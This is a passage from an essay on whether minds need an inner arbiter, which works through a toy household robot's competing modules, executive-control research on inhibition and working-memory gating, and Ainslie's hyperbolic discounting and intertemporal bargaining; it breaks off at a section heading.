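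They present this as a possibility and have no case in which the two hierarchies definitely diverge. A mismatch in vocabulary is also less damaging than it sounds. A list of what each baker, miller and driver wants might include paying the rent and never mention feeding the town, yet an economist can still trace how the town gets its bread. But she couldn't have worked out that the town was being fed just by adding up those wants, and we might likewise be unable to work out what a person wants from a complete list of what the neurons want. Dennett links the two by proposing that neurons do well by joining patterns of activity in which human purposes can be seen, and this is the part of his account that most needs evidence.

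### One body, one action

Dennett's favourite example of design without a designer is the termite castle. Tufts Now (2020) quotes him comparing it to the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks similar. Millions of termites build the castle without a leader, whereas Gaudí knew what he was doing and gave orders to people who gave orders to others. But Dennett said that Gaudí's own brain is more like the termite colony than we might expect, since each of its neurons is more clueless than a termite.

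The termite example shows persuasively how competence can arise without an arbiter, but it is much less persuasive about how conflicts are resolved. Termites that disagree can build two separate walls, but a person has only one body. The main difficulty for Minsky and Dennett is therefore that something must select a single action.

In one sense, nothing has to choose between competing subsystems. If Battery drives the robot's wheels towards the dock while Security drives them towards the front door, the robot will still follow one path, perhaps into the wall between the two. A body always does one thing, but we still need to explain why it does something that one of its parts was aiming at instead of a useless mixture.

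A contest can explain this without a judge. Take out the robot's adder and comparator and let each module push for its own favourite action, starting with the strength of its score. Connect the modules so that in every round each one loses a fifth of the combined strength of the other two, and drops out if it reaches zero. Rounded to one decimal place, the strengths go as follows:

| Round | Battery (dock) | Tidiness (clean) | Security (patrol) |
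|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

After six rounds only Battery is still pushing, and the robot docks. No component compared the three strengths or selected the largest. Battery didn't choose for the others either, because it didn't take dirt or open windows into account, and in an hour it may lose.

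Removing components shows the difference between this process and a part that chooses. If an engineer removed the comparator from the earlier design, the modules would go on producing scores, but the scores would have no effect. This robot has no such component. If she cut all the links between its modules, they would drive the wheels in different directions. An arbiter is by definition a part, so this robot doesn't have one.

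The contest still has a selection rule, built into its links. Someone decided that the modules should weaken each other, and by equal amounts. If Security's links were set so that the others couldn't weaken it, Security would win despite starting with the lowest score. The rule also affects how good the result is. Adding the scores sent the robot to clean the kitchen, which was a reasonable compromise among all the modules, while this contest sends it to the dock because Battery started with the highest score. The engineer could instead hold a contest between the three actions, starting from their totals of 11, 13 and 9, and cleaning would win again. Minsky and Dennett can fairly deny that a mind needs a separate part to settle its conflicts, but it still needs a rule for settling them. The rule doesn't start a regress, because the links don't have to decide to follow it.

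A contest does not always produce a winner. If Battery and Tidiness both start at 8, they weaken each other equally in every round, and both scores fall towards zero while the robot stands still. A small random disturbance would break the tie, and so would letting Battery's score rise as the charge runs down. Brain researchers have proposed both contests of this kind and a specialised structure that does the selecting, and experiments are needed to find out which a brain uses.

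Six rounds settle what the robot does now, but they don't make it finish what it starts. Minsky thought that people have the same trouble, and that nobody can persist with a plan simply by deciding to, because later events change their goals. We promise ourselves rewards, threaten ourselves with shame, drink coffee and set our jaws, and he thought these tricks were much like the ones we use to persuade our friends. The part that does the persuading doesn't have to be in charge of the others. It may sway them for an afternoon by promising a reward, such as a biscuit for finishing a page, but this often fails.

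## Whether simple parts can do the arbiter's work: evidence from the brain

The adder, the comparator and the contest between the robot's modules are only designs, which leaves open whether a brain uses parts this simple. Psychologists came to that question through an arbiter of their own. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, the system that keeps information, such as a telephone number, in mind while a person uses it. The model had a store for speech, a store for images and a "central executive" that directed attention and managed the two stores. Researchers could study the stores in some detail, but they assigned most of what the stores didn't explain to the executive. Baddeley acknowledged this, and used the term as a placeholder for abilities nobody had yet explained, much as Fodor used his little man who ties shoes.

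A placeholder does harm when people treat it as an explanation. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, describe early theories in which a single executive controlled the systems below it. These theories could list what the executive controlled but not explain how it did so. In 2000 the psychologists Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver urged their colleagues: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" The idiots were simple processes like those Dennett had put at the bottom of his hierarchy.

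Researchers did divide the executive into separate abilities. Studies of how people differ suggested at least three: shifting (changing from one task to another), updating (changing what working memory holds) and inhibition (suppressing distractions and unwanted actions). Verbruggen and colleagues thought this division had mostly produced more homunculi. A psychologist who says that someone is slow to stop an action because her inhibition is weak has only described her slowness in other words.

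### What it takes to stop pressing a button

Inhibition is a good test case because psychologists have a standard way to measure it. In a stop-signal task, volunteers press a button as soon as they see a shape, but on a minority of trials a tone signals them not to. Researchers use the results to estimate how long each person needs to cancel an action. They used to treat this time as the speed of a single inhibiting process, and Verbruggen and his colleagues admit they had done so too.

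But people can't obey a tone they haven't noticed. Adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often do badly at this task, which researchers blamed on poor inhibition. One study recorded the brain's response to the tone about a tenth of a second after it sounded. In people without ADHD, this response was larger when they managed to stop than when they failed. Adults with ADHD showed no such difference, so some of their trouble may be in noticing the tone. Researchers who assume that a single inhibitor does the stopping would have no reason to test for this.

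Verbruggen and colleagues replace the inhibitor with three processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out. They model the first two much as the drift-diffusion model does, but with a separate counter for each option. In their example, somebody sees a bag of crisps and a carrot. Evidence for eating each one accumulates, and she eats the one whose counter reaches its threshold first. Even if she has a strong habit of eating crisps, the carrot can win if its counter starts nearer the threshold, or if it suppresses the crisps counter more than it is suppressed in return. This is close to the contest between the robot's modules. Models of this kind fit people's behaviour well in simple choices and in stopping tasks, so the idea of such a contest has empirical support.

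Simple parts may also be able to notice that something has gone wrong, without an intelligent supervisor. Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, measures conflict, meaning how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time. High conflict then strengthens attention to whatever matters for the task. Minsky's B-brain had to recognise that the A-brain was confused, and a simple measure of conflict could do this by multiplying the strengths of the two competing responses. With Battery at 8 and Tidiness at 7, the robot's conflict would be 56, and if Tidiness dropped to 1 it would be 8.

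The evidence about where this happens in the brain is less clear. Widge, Heilbronner and Hayden (2019), in *Prefrontal cortex and cognitive control*, report that brain imaging often shows the region active when people face conflict, but recordings from single neurons in monkeys generally have not shown a conflict signal there. They suspect that the artificial tasks given to monkeys may be part of the reason. The proposed mechanism is simple enough to replace a homunculus, but the brain may not use it.

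Control can also happen in advance, when people prepare a response. McLaren was once cycling towards a side road and held out his arm to signal that he was turning into it. A driver opposite, waiting to turn into the same road, immediately pulled out and knocked him off his bicycle. The psychologists guess that the driver had prepared the turn so thoroughly that any conspicuous movement could set it off. One anecdote doesn't establish this, but experiments have found similar effects, in which an instruction that people have prepared to follow triggers a response even when it is irrelevant. An arbiter that deliberated at the moment of action should have noticed that the arm belonged to a cyclist with the right of way.

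### Who sets up the counters?

A researcher gave the crisps and the carrot their counters. Verbruggen and colleagues raise this problem with their own framework, writing that "there is still a homunculus lurking". A mechanism that picks the winner doesn't explain how the options, thresholds and connections came to suit the task. The same question arose about the weights in the robot's adder.

Their answer is that people use rules and build new ones out of old ones. If someone asks you to tap your right foot whenever you see the letter *x* on a page, you can probably do it at once. You have tapped your foot before, and you have searched a page for a word, so your brain only needs to link two things it can already do. Ryle's regress does not return as long as the linking is automatic.

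The first rules still need explaining. Trial and reward can account for simple ones, such as a child's discovery that a button turns on a light, but more abstract rules are harder. In one set of experiments, people and a simple learning network responded to circles that appeared in three places on a screen, A, B and C, in patterned sequences such as A, B, B, then some Cs, then B, B, A. The network learned to respond faster and more accurately, but small departures from the familiar sequences disrupted its performance. People who hadn't noticed the pattern did about the same. But some people worked out that there were always as many Bs before the Cs as after them, and they coped almost perfectly with new sequences. The network never did. Verbruggen and his colleagues think that richer networks with the same kind of learning could do it, given enough experience, and they call the general problem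 one of the harder questions in psychology. So there is a mechanism for selecting between given options, but only part of one for the competence that supplies good options.

### A gate that learns when to open

Updating has a more complete explanation. Working memory must hold on to a rule despite distractions but drop it when it stops being useful, and whatever makes holding on easier makes dropping harder. Several theorists have proposed a "gate" on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. New signals can't disturb what the region is holding while the gate is shut, but they can replace it when the gate opens. This raises the question of who opens the gate.

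In the Cross-Task Generalization model, or XT, nobody does. Kriete and Noelle (2015), in *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, describe how this simulated network takes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the cards vary in colour, shape and number. The person taking the test learns only whether each card went on the right pile. Once she has sorted ten cards in a row correctly, the experimenter changes the rule without telling her. The network works roughly as follows:

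1. Input units represent the features of the objects in front of it. Other units can indicate which feature matters, but in this test the researchers leave them off.
2. A layer standing for the prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity, which strengthens the processing of one kind of feature, such as colour. The units in this layer excite each other, so the pattern persists.
3. The network responds, and a correct response brings a reward.
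4. A separate unit, the critic, receives the prefrontal pattern and estimates how much reward to expect.
5. The difference between expected and actual reward acts on the gate. If things went better than expected, it stabilises the pattern. If they went worse, it weakens the pattern, and the inputs can produce a new one.
6. The same difference adjusts the critic's connections, so that its next estimate is better.

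The difference in step 5 is the temporal difference error:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *V*(*t*) is the critic's estimate of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the network has been sorting by colour, a correct card earns 1, the critic's estimate is 0.8, and each card is a separate episode, so *V*(*t* + 1) is 0. A correct card gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the colour pattern becomes more stable. When the experimenter switches to shape, the next wrong card gives 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the colour pattern becomes unstable. The network may sort by number next and be wrong again before it reaches shape, without any part of it working out that the rule changed.

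The signal probably has a counterpart in the brain. Neurons that release dopamine appear to fire more when an animal's prospects of reward improve and less when they worsen. XT had already reproduced the scores of healthy people and of people with frontal brain damage on card sorting and on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Kriete and Noelle then weakened dopamine's effect on the prefrontal layer. The network now had trouble changing its sorting rule but did no worse than usual on the Stroop task, the pattern researchers had found in people with autism.

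Some people with ADHD show the reverse, with poor inhibition but no marked trouble changing rules. This is decent evidence that keeping to a rule and changing it depend on different processes, whichever model is right. The case for this particular model is weaker, because a network can match human scores on two tests without working as a brain does, and the evidence of abnormal dopamine in autism is mixed.

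XT's error signal also acts on everything the prefrontal layer is holding, so it could disrupt someone's memory of a shopping list when she only needs to change her route to the shop. Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly developed a related model in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, open the gate to one part of the prefrontal cortex while leaving others shut.

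The gate answers the homunculus objection better than "updating" does, because the critic only has to produce a number and improve it by trial and error. The rest of the network's competence came from long training, in which researchers gave it simple tasks that all required attention to one feature at a time and corrected its answers. The researchers also decided what counted as a reward, though what that implies about the network's aims is an open question.

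### Four neurons in place of an executive

In an August 2026 preprint, *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, Van Gils, Sommers and colleagues present a simulated network that controls its own memory and, they say, contains no control homunculus. Their earlier model used hand-written conditional rules for control, and they accept that it was open to the homunculus objection. In the new model, simulated neurons do everything, each with a firing rate between 0 and 1.

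The network receives short sentences in an artificial language, one word at a time. To store "a big blue square", a memory neuron strengthens its connections to the neurons for *big*, *blue* and *square* while they are active together. One of these words can later reactivate the others. The memory neurons suppress each other, so normally only one stays active. When the network receives something new, a little random noise determines which unused neuron will store it.

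A contest like this isn't enough when two memories fit equally well. Suppose the network has stored a big blue square and a small blue triangle, and the next sentence starts with "blue". Random noise would decide the contest, and the wrong shape would win about half the time. It is better to wait for the next word, so the network has a second set of memory neurons that don't suppress each other, which lets the square and the triangle both be active. An "ambiguity" neuron fires only when it gets input from more than one of these neurons, and while it fires it holds back the contest in the first set. When the word "big" arrives, only the square still fits, so the ambiguity neuron stops firing and the contest goes ahead.

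Waiting for more information is something we'd expect of a good judge. Here a threshold does it, and the neuron with the threshold has no access to what is blue or square. It is one of four control neurons, which also suppress each other so that only one is active at a time. To find out what each contributed, the researchers disconnected them one by one and repeated the tests:

| Control neuron | When it fires | What happens without it |
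|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The input matches nothing in memory | The network fails every task |
| Existing | The input matches something in memory | No effect on any task |
| Ambiguity | The input matches two or more memories | The network can't tell apart two things that share a feature |
| Suppression | A sentence ends | Separate memories merge into one |

With everything connected, the network scored above 95% on all 14 of its tasks, such as learning something from a single sentence, adding to a memory over several sentences and keeping up to four memories apart. It did just as well without the "existing" neuron, so a neuron's plausible name doesn't show that the network depends on it.

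Van Gils and colleagues address two worries that Monsell and Driver had raised. The first was that nobody could explain how nerve cells might carry out executive control. The network shows one way they might, using only processes known to occur in brains. The second was that a central controller seems out of place in the brain, whose work is spread over so many regions. They reply that the four neurons can do nothing alone, because the memory neurons do most of the detecting, and that each of the four represents a state that is probably widespread in a real brain.

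The first reply is convincing for the jobs the network does, but the experimenters supplied part of the timing. An end-of-sentence marker activates the suppression neuron directly, and a word meaning "a" rather than "the" activates the novelty neuron. They also tuned the network's settings by hand, and think these probably fit the sentence patterns in their tests too closely.

They leave the harder jobs to future mechanisms. The network can't search its memories, because it moves to another one only when a new word prompts it. Nor can it represent who did what to whom, as in "A man bit his dog", which would require storing one memory as part of another. They write that the control network must be extended to "orchestrate" such combinations, but that word is a new placeholder for an unexplained mechanism. Reggia, Katz and Davis (2018), in *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating*,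 use the term "computational explanatory gap" for the general difficulty of explaining how neural networks could produce abilities such as planning and reasoning, and the network's four control neurons close a small part of that gap.

### A shared brake

Even if the executive is divided into parts, different conflicts in the brain may share a solution. In *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, Apšvalka, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) asked whether people use the same brain regions to stop a movement and to stop a memory from coming to mind. They taught 24 volunteers pairs of words, then scanned their brains during two tasks that alternated every 30 seconds. One was a stop-signal task with coloured circles and a beep. In the other, the volunteers saw the first word of a pair. They recalled its partner if the word was green and tried to keep the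 partner out of mind if it was red.

Trying not to remember words modestly reduced later recall. People recalled 72% of the words they had suppressed and 77% of the words they had learned but not seen in the scanner. Those who stopped a button press faster also tended to forget more of the suppressed words. The correlation between stopping time and forgetting was −0.49 after the researchers removed one outlier. With a different estimate of stopping time, it was −0.38, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

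Two regions on the right side of the prefrontal cortex were more active both when people stopped a movement and when they stopped a memory. The team found much the same overlap when it combined 40 earlier studies of stopping actions with 16 of suppressing thoughts. The team then trained a program to tell stopping from responding by the pattern of brain activity in one task, and tested it on the other task. The program was right 58% of the time using activity in the upper region and 60% using the lower one, where guessing would give 50%. It did no better than guessing when it used activity in the motor cortex, which drives movement, or the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. Finally, the team compared 73 statistical models of how these four regions influence each other. In the best model, both prefrontal regions acted on the motor cortex when people stopped a movement and on the hippocampus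 when they stopped a memory. The two prefrontal regions also influenced each other and received signals back from the regions they were controlling.

This is evidence for some centralisation, and it fits other findings that damage or electrical stimulation in these regions disrupts stopping. But 58% and 60% are only slightly above chance. Activity in these regions also differed between the tasks, enough for another program to identify the kind of stopping with 70% accuracy in the upper region and 82% in the lower. And the model comparison can only find the best of the 73 models the researchers proposed.

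Another puzzle is that, in the upper region, a program trained on stopping actions recognised thought suppression 77% of the time in the first of eight rounds but only 40% in the last. Apšvalka and colleagues suggest that people had by then weakened the unwanted memories and had less to suppress. That could explain a fall to 50%, but it doesn't obviously explain a fall below that.

Verbruggen and his colleagues would also want to know what the shared process is. Both tasks require people to notice a signal, a beep or a red word, that reverses what they were about to do. The overlap could come partly from noticing the signal and partly from stopping. The 2022 study found little sign that one region handles noticing and the other handles stopping, but the researchers accept that brain imaging may be too slow to separate the two processes.

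If the shared process is stopping, the brain has something like a single brake for different responses. That would help a lot in settling conflicts, because the brake could hold back a strong habit long enough for a weaker option to win. It would need very little intelligence, and it wouldn't have to determine which option should win. In the scanner, the beep and the red letters determined that.

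### Whose goal was it?

There is fairly good evidence that simple processes can settle a conflict, and growing evidence that they can produce some kinds of competence. The evidence bears much less on unity of aim, largely because the volunteers in these experiments pressed buttons, sorted cards and suppressed words at someone else's request. Verbruggen and his colleagues distinguish a goal (what a person is trying to achieve) from a rule (how to achieve it). They say that goals activate rules, but they concentrate on the rules.

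Widge and colleagues divide control into maintaining a representation of one's goals, monitoring progress and adjusting one's behaviour, and they compare this to an engineer's control system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does all three. The comparison explains how a system can pursue a target, but not where the target comes from, since a person sets the thermostat. Widge and colleagues also describe a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who touches a public doorknob and feels driven to wash his hands, but delays because his therapy requires it. They rank the therapy above washing as a "higher-order" goal, but do not explain how it came to rank higher.

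People with damage to the sides of the prefrontal cortex can sometimes understand an instruction and still fail to act on it, which psychologists call goal neglect. Being able to state an aim is therefore different from being guided by it, and the second depends on brain mechanisms that can fail. In another study, electrical stimulation at the front of the anterior cingulate cortex gave two patients a feeling of "the will to persevere". The researchers did not test whether the patients then persevered at anything. Even if they did, the will to persevere is as useful for finishing a bad plan as a good one, and a person may feel it about several incompatible projects at the same time.

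## What happens to the arbiter's own aims

Suppose an engineer opens up an arbiter that wants a quiet house and finds a microphone, a list of how much noise each action made last time, and a comparator that outputs the lowest number. None of these parts wants quiet. She can therefore break an aim down into simpler parts, much as Dennett did with competence, until she reaches parts that have no aims.

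But the parts explain only how the arbiter gets what it wants, not why it wants quiet instead of noise. If the engineer rewires the comparator to pass on the highest number, the arbiter will use the same simple parts to seek out noise as skilfully as it used to avoid it. To explain its preference, we need its history, which may involve an owner who asked for a quiet robot, or a process of trial and error that happened to favour one.

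Saying that an agent sets its own aims starts another regress. In his draft chapter, Minsky asks how anyone could decide that a goal is worthwhile without already knowing what is worthwhile. He noticed that parents teach children to dismiss such questions, and he thought that evolution, not reason, determines who is left to ask them. A chain of aims that justify other aims has to end with one that nobody chose, such as wanting to drink when thirsty. An arbiter can have unchosen aims without being defective, but a difficulty arises when a theorist uses the arbiter's aims to explain why the whole mind pursues one thing. That difficulty depends on the kind of arbiter.

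### A rule with no preferences

The circuit that adds up the household robot's scores is a selection rule. Picking the option with the highest total doesn't give it an aim of its own, because the result depends entirely on the modules' scores. If all nine scores were zero, the three options would tie, whereas an arbiter that wanted quiet would still send the robot to its dock.

A theorist must still explain why the mind has this rule, but design, learning or natural selection can account for it. None of these requires another inner chooser, so the regress doesn't start again. The rule can bias the outcome even though it has no preferences.

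Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a group of parts. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Kaj Sotala imagines a robot in which each part votes for a thought, such as an intention to cook breakfast. At each moment a random draw selects one of the proposed thoughts, with odds in proportion to its votes. The robot acts on an intention only if it stays selected for several moments, which gives opposing parts time to get something else selected.

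Suppose the household robot picked an intention at random at each moment, with chances proportional to its totals of 11 for docking, 13 for cleaning and 9 for patrolling. Cleaning would then have a 39% chance at each moment. If an intention had to win three moments in a row, cleaning would be the first to do so about 49% of the time, docking 32% and patrolling 19%. The three-in-a-row rule helps whichever option is already ahead, although no part of the robot has that as an aim.

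### A selector that learns

A selector can also adjust its weights according to results. Sotala reports a model of this kind in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, drawing on Redgrave and other neuroscientists. Different systems in the brain send bids for actions to the basal ganglia, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals. His example is a diner in Jurassic Park. Hunger keeps her at the table until two velociraptors come through the window. Fear then outbids hunger, and she runs.

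Learning changes how much each bid counts. Someone who looks at his phone whenever he is bored may try to let his mind wander instead. At first the old habit usually wins, and he has to deliberately support the new one. If the new habit is more pleasant, its bids gain weight until it wins without help.

Suppose the household robot's selector multiplies each module's scores by a weight, and all the weights start at 1. Each time the owner praises the robot for cleaning, Tidiness's weight goes up by 0.1, so after three rounds of praise it is 1.3. Then somebody breaks a window. With equal weights, the robot would leave the kitchen to look, as it did earlier when Security raised its score for patrolling to 11. With the new weight, cleaning wins 15.1 to 14.6, so the robot mops the kitchen instead of checking the window.

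The selector would still favor no module if every score were zero, although it seems to have acquired an aim, since no module called for the robot to neglect the window. The weight of 1.3 only records what the owner praised, so the theorist must explain the praise. If it comes from the owner, or in an animal from something like a rise in blood sugar, the explanation doesn't lead to another arbiter. If the theorist instead posits an inner judge who decides when things have gone well, that judge needs aims to judge by, and the regress starts again. The learned gate on working memory avoided the regress because its critic only had to predict rewards that the researchers gave.

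It also matters which parts can affect the signal. Minsky warned that no single way of thinking should have too much control over credit assignment, the process in which a mind identifies the parts that contributed to a success and strengthens them. A part with such control could make itself grow without limit. Suppose the engineer lets Tidiness give the praise, and it praises every cleaning. After 26 cleanings its weight is 3.6. When the charge is nearly gone, Battery scores docking at 20 and cleaning at 0, but cleaning wins 26.2 to 25.6, and the robot cleans until it runs out of power in the middle of the floor.

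Minsky thought it would be just as dangerous for a part of the mind to control pleasure and pain, because it might force the person to go without sleep or food. He thought such calamities were rare, but that many common disorders come from "mental parasites", his name for parts of the mind that grow in this way.

### The arbiter as a fourth scorer

Now suppose the arbiter has a preference of its own. The robot's manufacturer hopes that passers-by will notice its product, so it builds the arbiter to favour being visible from the street. The dock is in a cupboard and the kitchen is at the back of the house, but a patrol goes past the front windows. The arbiter therefore adds 5 to patrolling's total:

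| | Dock | Clean | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Tidiness | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Arbiter | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The arbiter's preference makes the robot go on patrol instead of cleaning the kitchen. But the arbiter's row works just like the other three. If the engineer moved the preference into a new module called Publicity, which scored the actions 0, 0 and 5, the robot would behave exactly the same. So the arbiter was doing two jobs that the engineer can separate. It was a fourth scorer with an aim, and it was also a circuit with no aim that added up the scores and picked the largest total.

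The same reasoning settles how to classify the arbiter that counts Security's scores twice. Doubling them is the same as adding a fourth scorer that always gives the same scores as Security. The totals become 13, 14 and 15, and the robot goes on patrol. This arbiter has no aim that Security lacks, but it isn't neutral.

An arbiter's preference and its procedure are separate even when the procedure doesn't involve addition. The arbiter might consult its preference only to break ties, or use it to veto certain actions, but in each case the procedure determines when the preference counts. If the procedure were just another preference, something else would have to determine when that one counted.

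Something also has to limit the arbiter's preference. If the arbiter added only 3 points, patrolling would reach 12 and the robot would still clean the kitchen. If it added 500, the robot would patrol until its battery ran out. A theorist who wants to explain why the arbiter adds 5 faces a dilemma. If a second arbiter limits the first by judging how much visibility ought to matter, the second has a preference too. It becomes a fifth scorer, and something must limit it as well. If a rule or a balance among the parts limits the arbiter, such as a cap of 5 points on what it may add, there is no regress, but then the cap and the adding circuit unify the robot. The arbiter's wish for visibility is one of the four things they combine, and it does no more to unify the robot than Tidiness's interest in the floor.

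Minsky made a similar argument in his chapter against a fictional Vitalist, who complains that Minsky's theories have plenty of parts but no wholes and wants some kind of living cement to hold the parts together. Minsky replied that whatever the cement was, even a central Self, somebody would have to describe its parts and say what held them together. This argument doesn't work against a thing with no parts, and a single fixed preference has almost none. But the theorist would still have to explain how that preference holds the *other* parts together, and adding 5 to a total doesn't hold them together.

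### An arbiter that always gets its way

A defender of inner arbiters can avoid the dilemma by denying that anything has to restrain the arbiter. The arbiter wins every conflict, so the robot's only aim is the arbiter's.

An arbiter that added 500 to patrolling would win every conflict but do badly by its own standard. The battery would run out, perhaps in a back corridor where nobody could see the robot from the street. A cleverer arbiter would use Battery's scores to judge when to send the robot to recharge, since a robot with a flat battery can't go past the windows. It might also have the robot wash the front windows but leave the kitchen floor dirty. The engineer could then predict most of what the robot did from a single aim. If she moved the dock to a front window, for example, she could expect the robot to spend nearly all its time there.

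An arbiter's aims can be the whole robot's aims, at least as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. But this arbiter has to understand how charge, dirt and broken glass all affect visibility, so the theorist has to explain a great deal of competence. The modules also no longer compete with it. They now report their scores to a single agent, which leaves no conflict for an arbiter to settle.

People don't seem to work like this. Minsky pointed out that hunger, pain and loud noises can interrupt whatever a person is trying to do. Even in the robot, the arbiter's choice prevails only because the engineer gave the modules no means of moving the wheels themselves. The arbiter's aim determines which single aim the robot has, but it doesn't explain why the other parts follow the arbiter.

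### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks it is hard to explain why people follow orders even in an army. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), he argues that leaders have to back up their orders with a great deal of unspoken bargaining, or their followers won't obey. He thinks the same is true of a person who makes a plan, because she has to persuade herself to keep to it every time she is tempted to abandon it.

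One rival theory treats willpower as something like a muscle that adds its strength to the weaker side. Ainslie asks what directs the muscle. It has to act against whatever the person wants most at the moment, so something other than her strongest motive must be guiding it. The theory also leaves unclear what stops the muscle from strengthening the temptation instead. Even if a homunculus directed the muscle, the theory wouldn't explain why someone can resist overeating but not cigarettes.

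Ainslie starts instead from how people and animals value rewards that they have to wait for. In many experiments, the value falls roughly along a hyperbola:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose a dieter values a dessert at 10 and the benefit of skipping it at 20, but the benefit comes two days after the meal. Suppose also that *k* is 1 per day.

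| When she decides | Dessert | Skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Four days before the meal | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| At the table, for tonight only | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| At the table, for seven nights at once | 25.9 | 26.6 |

Four days ahead she intends to skip the dessert, but at the table she wants it. If she could decide for the whole week at once, she would narrowly choose to skip it. Economists usually assume that rewards lose a constant proportion of their value for each day of delay. If she discounted that way, neither the delay nor deciding for the whole week at once could change her mind.

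In an experiment Ainslie describes, Kirby and Guastello gave students five weekly choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. The students took the larger sum more often when they had to decide for all five weeks together. Ainslie and Monterosso found a similar effect in rats, which is useful evidence because rats don't try to please an experimenter or live up to a theory of how they ought to choose.

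People can rarely commit themselves to a week of choices in advance. In Ainslie's account, a dieter treats tonight's choice as a precedent. If she gives in tonight, she has less reason to expect she will hold out tomorrow, so her later self has less to lose by giving in too. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. Tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's, but the prospect of losing confidence discourages giving in much as punishment would.

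He demonstrated the idea to a conference audience by asking them to imagine a game show. The host goes along the rows, and each person says "cooperate" or "defect". A defector gets one euro. If someone cooperates, she and everyone else in the audience get ten cents each. The game ends at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. If exactly twenty people play, each gets two euros if all cooperate and one euro if all defect. A person who cooperates gives up 90 cents, so cooperating pays only if her example leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Nobody enforces cooperation, but it may last as long as the players believe it will.

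Monterosso and Ainslie also imagined a smoker who is trying to quit. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. She then has little reason to refuse today's cigarette. She also has little reason to refuse if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, because one more cigarette hardly matters. Today's choice therefore seems to matter mostly as evidence of what she will do later. This is a persuasive account of one motive for self-control, but she might also refuse for other reasons, such as a cough.

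There is less direct evidence for the bargaining. When Ainslie and his colleagues played the game for real money with recovering addicts, social pressure had more influence than the money. He admits that nobody could yet observe the separate steps of such bargaining inside one person. In a two-person version played on computers, cooperation could not fully repair the damage from a defection, which fits an old observation that one lapse can undo many victories.

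In this account, the dieter's wish to be fit can win without an arbiter that wants it, because all her successive selves want it to some degree, while each craving belongs mainly to the self at the table. Ainslie (2001), in *Breakdown of Will*, describes people as populations of bargaining agents rather than a chain of command. Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of the same name, notes that the title is a pun, referring both to failures of will and to taking the will apart like a machine.

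Someone still has to decide whether a dessert on Thanksgiving counts as a lapse, and this could bring the arbiter back. Ainslie answers that the self who wants the dessert does the interpreting, but has a reason to be careful, since an excuse that her later selves could use every night would wreck the diet. He also thinks this caution makes people rigid, because someone afraid of setting a precedent may refuse harmless exceptions. The account explains the self's aims better than its competence. A self that can foresee how its later selves will reason is already clever, and although Ainslie thinks such skills could develop by trial and error, he doesn't show each step.

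### Markets and protectors

Ainslie calls the ego a product of an internal marketplace and compares it to Adam Smith's unseen hand. The household robot could have a market too, in which each part receives 15 credits every morning and pays its bid whenever it wins control. The part that favours visibility could buy three patrols at 5 credits each, if no other part outbid it, but would then have no credits until the next morning. Nobody has to judge how much visibility should matter, though somebody has to set the allowance. A part that could issue its own credits would be as dangerous as Tidiness was when it could praise itself. A market ends the regress because it is a selection rule, and it usefully reduces a part's influence after that part has won control.

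Parts can also restrain one another when none has direct control. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* that Sotala quotes, Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and the anger kept him awake, although Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort. Minsky explains that the part of him that wanted to work used anger to hold off sleep. He thought this indirect method was safer, because if that part could simply switch sleep off, he would soon wear himself out.

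Sotala describes a mind that copes by adding parts he calls protectors, each of which overrides the person's ordinary planning to prevent something that once went badly. In his example, Eric learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe, so he develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he promises too much, and a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for favours. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for the promises he can't keep.

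No protector is in charge of the rest, and the series stops when the remaining harm is bearable. Sotala thinks that such a system in effect makes a rough calculation of expected benefit, giving the parts' concerns weights that evolution and culture have set. Eric's case suggests that the calculation can be very rough. His protectors produce fairly consistent behaviour, but he ends up with a depression that he would hardly call his aim. Mutual constraint can therefore end the regress without giving anyone an aim worth having. In a changed or very stressful environment, the protectors may also set one another off until Eric has almost no freedom to plan.

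### A leader with no agenda

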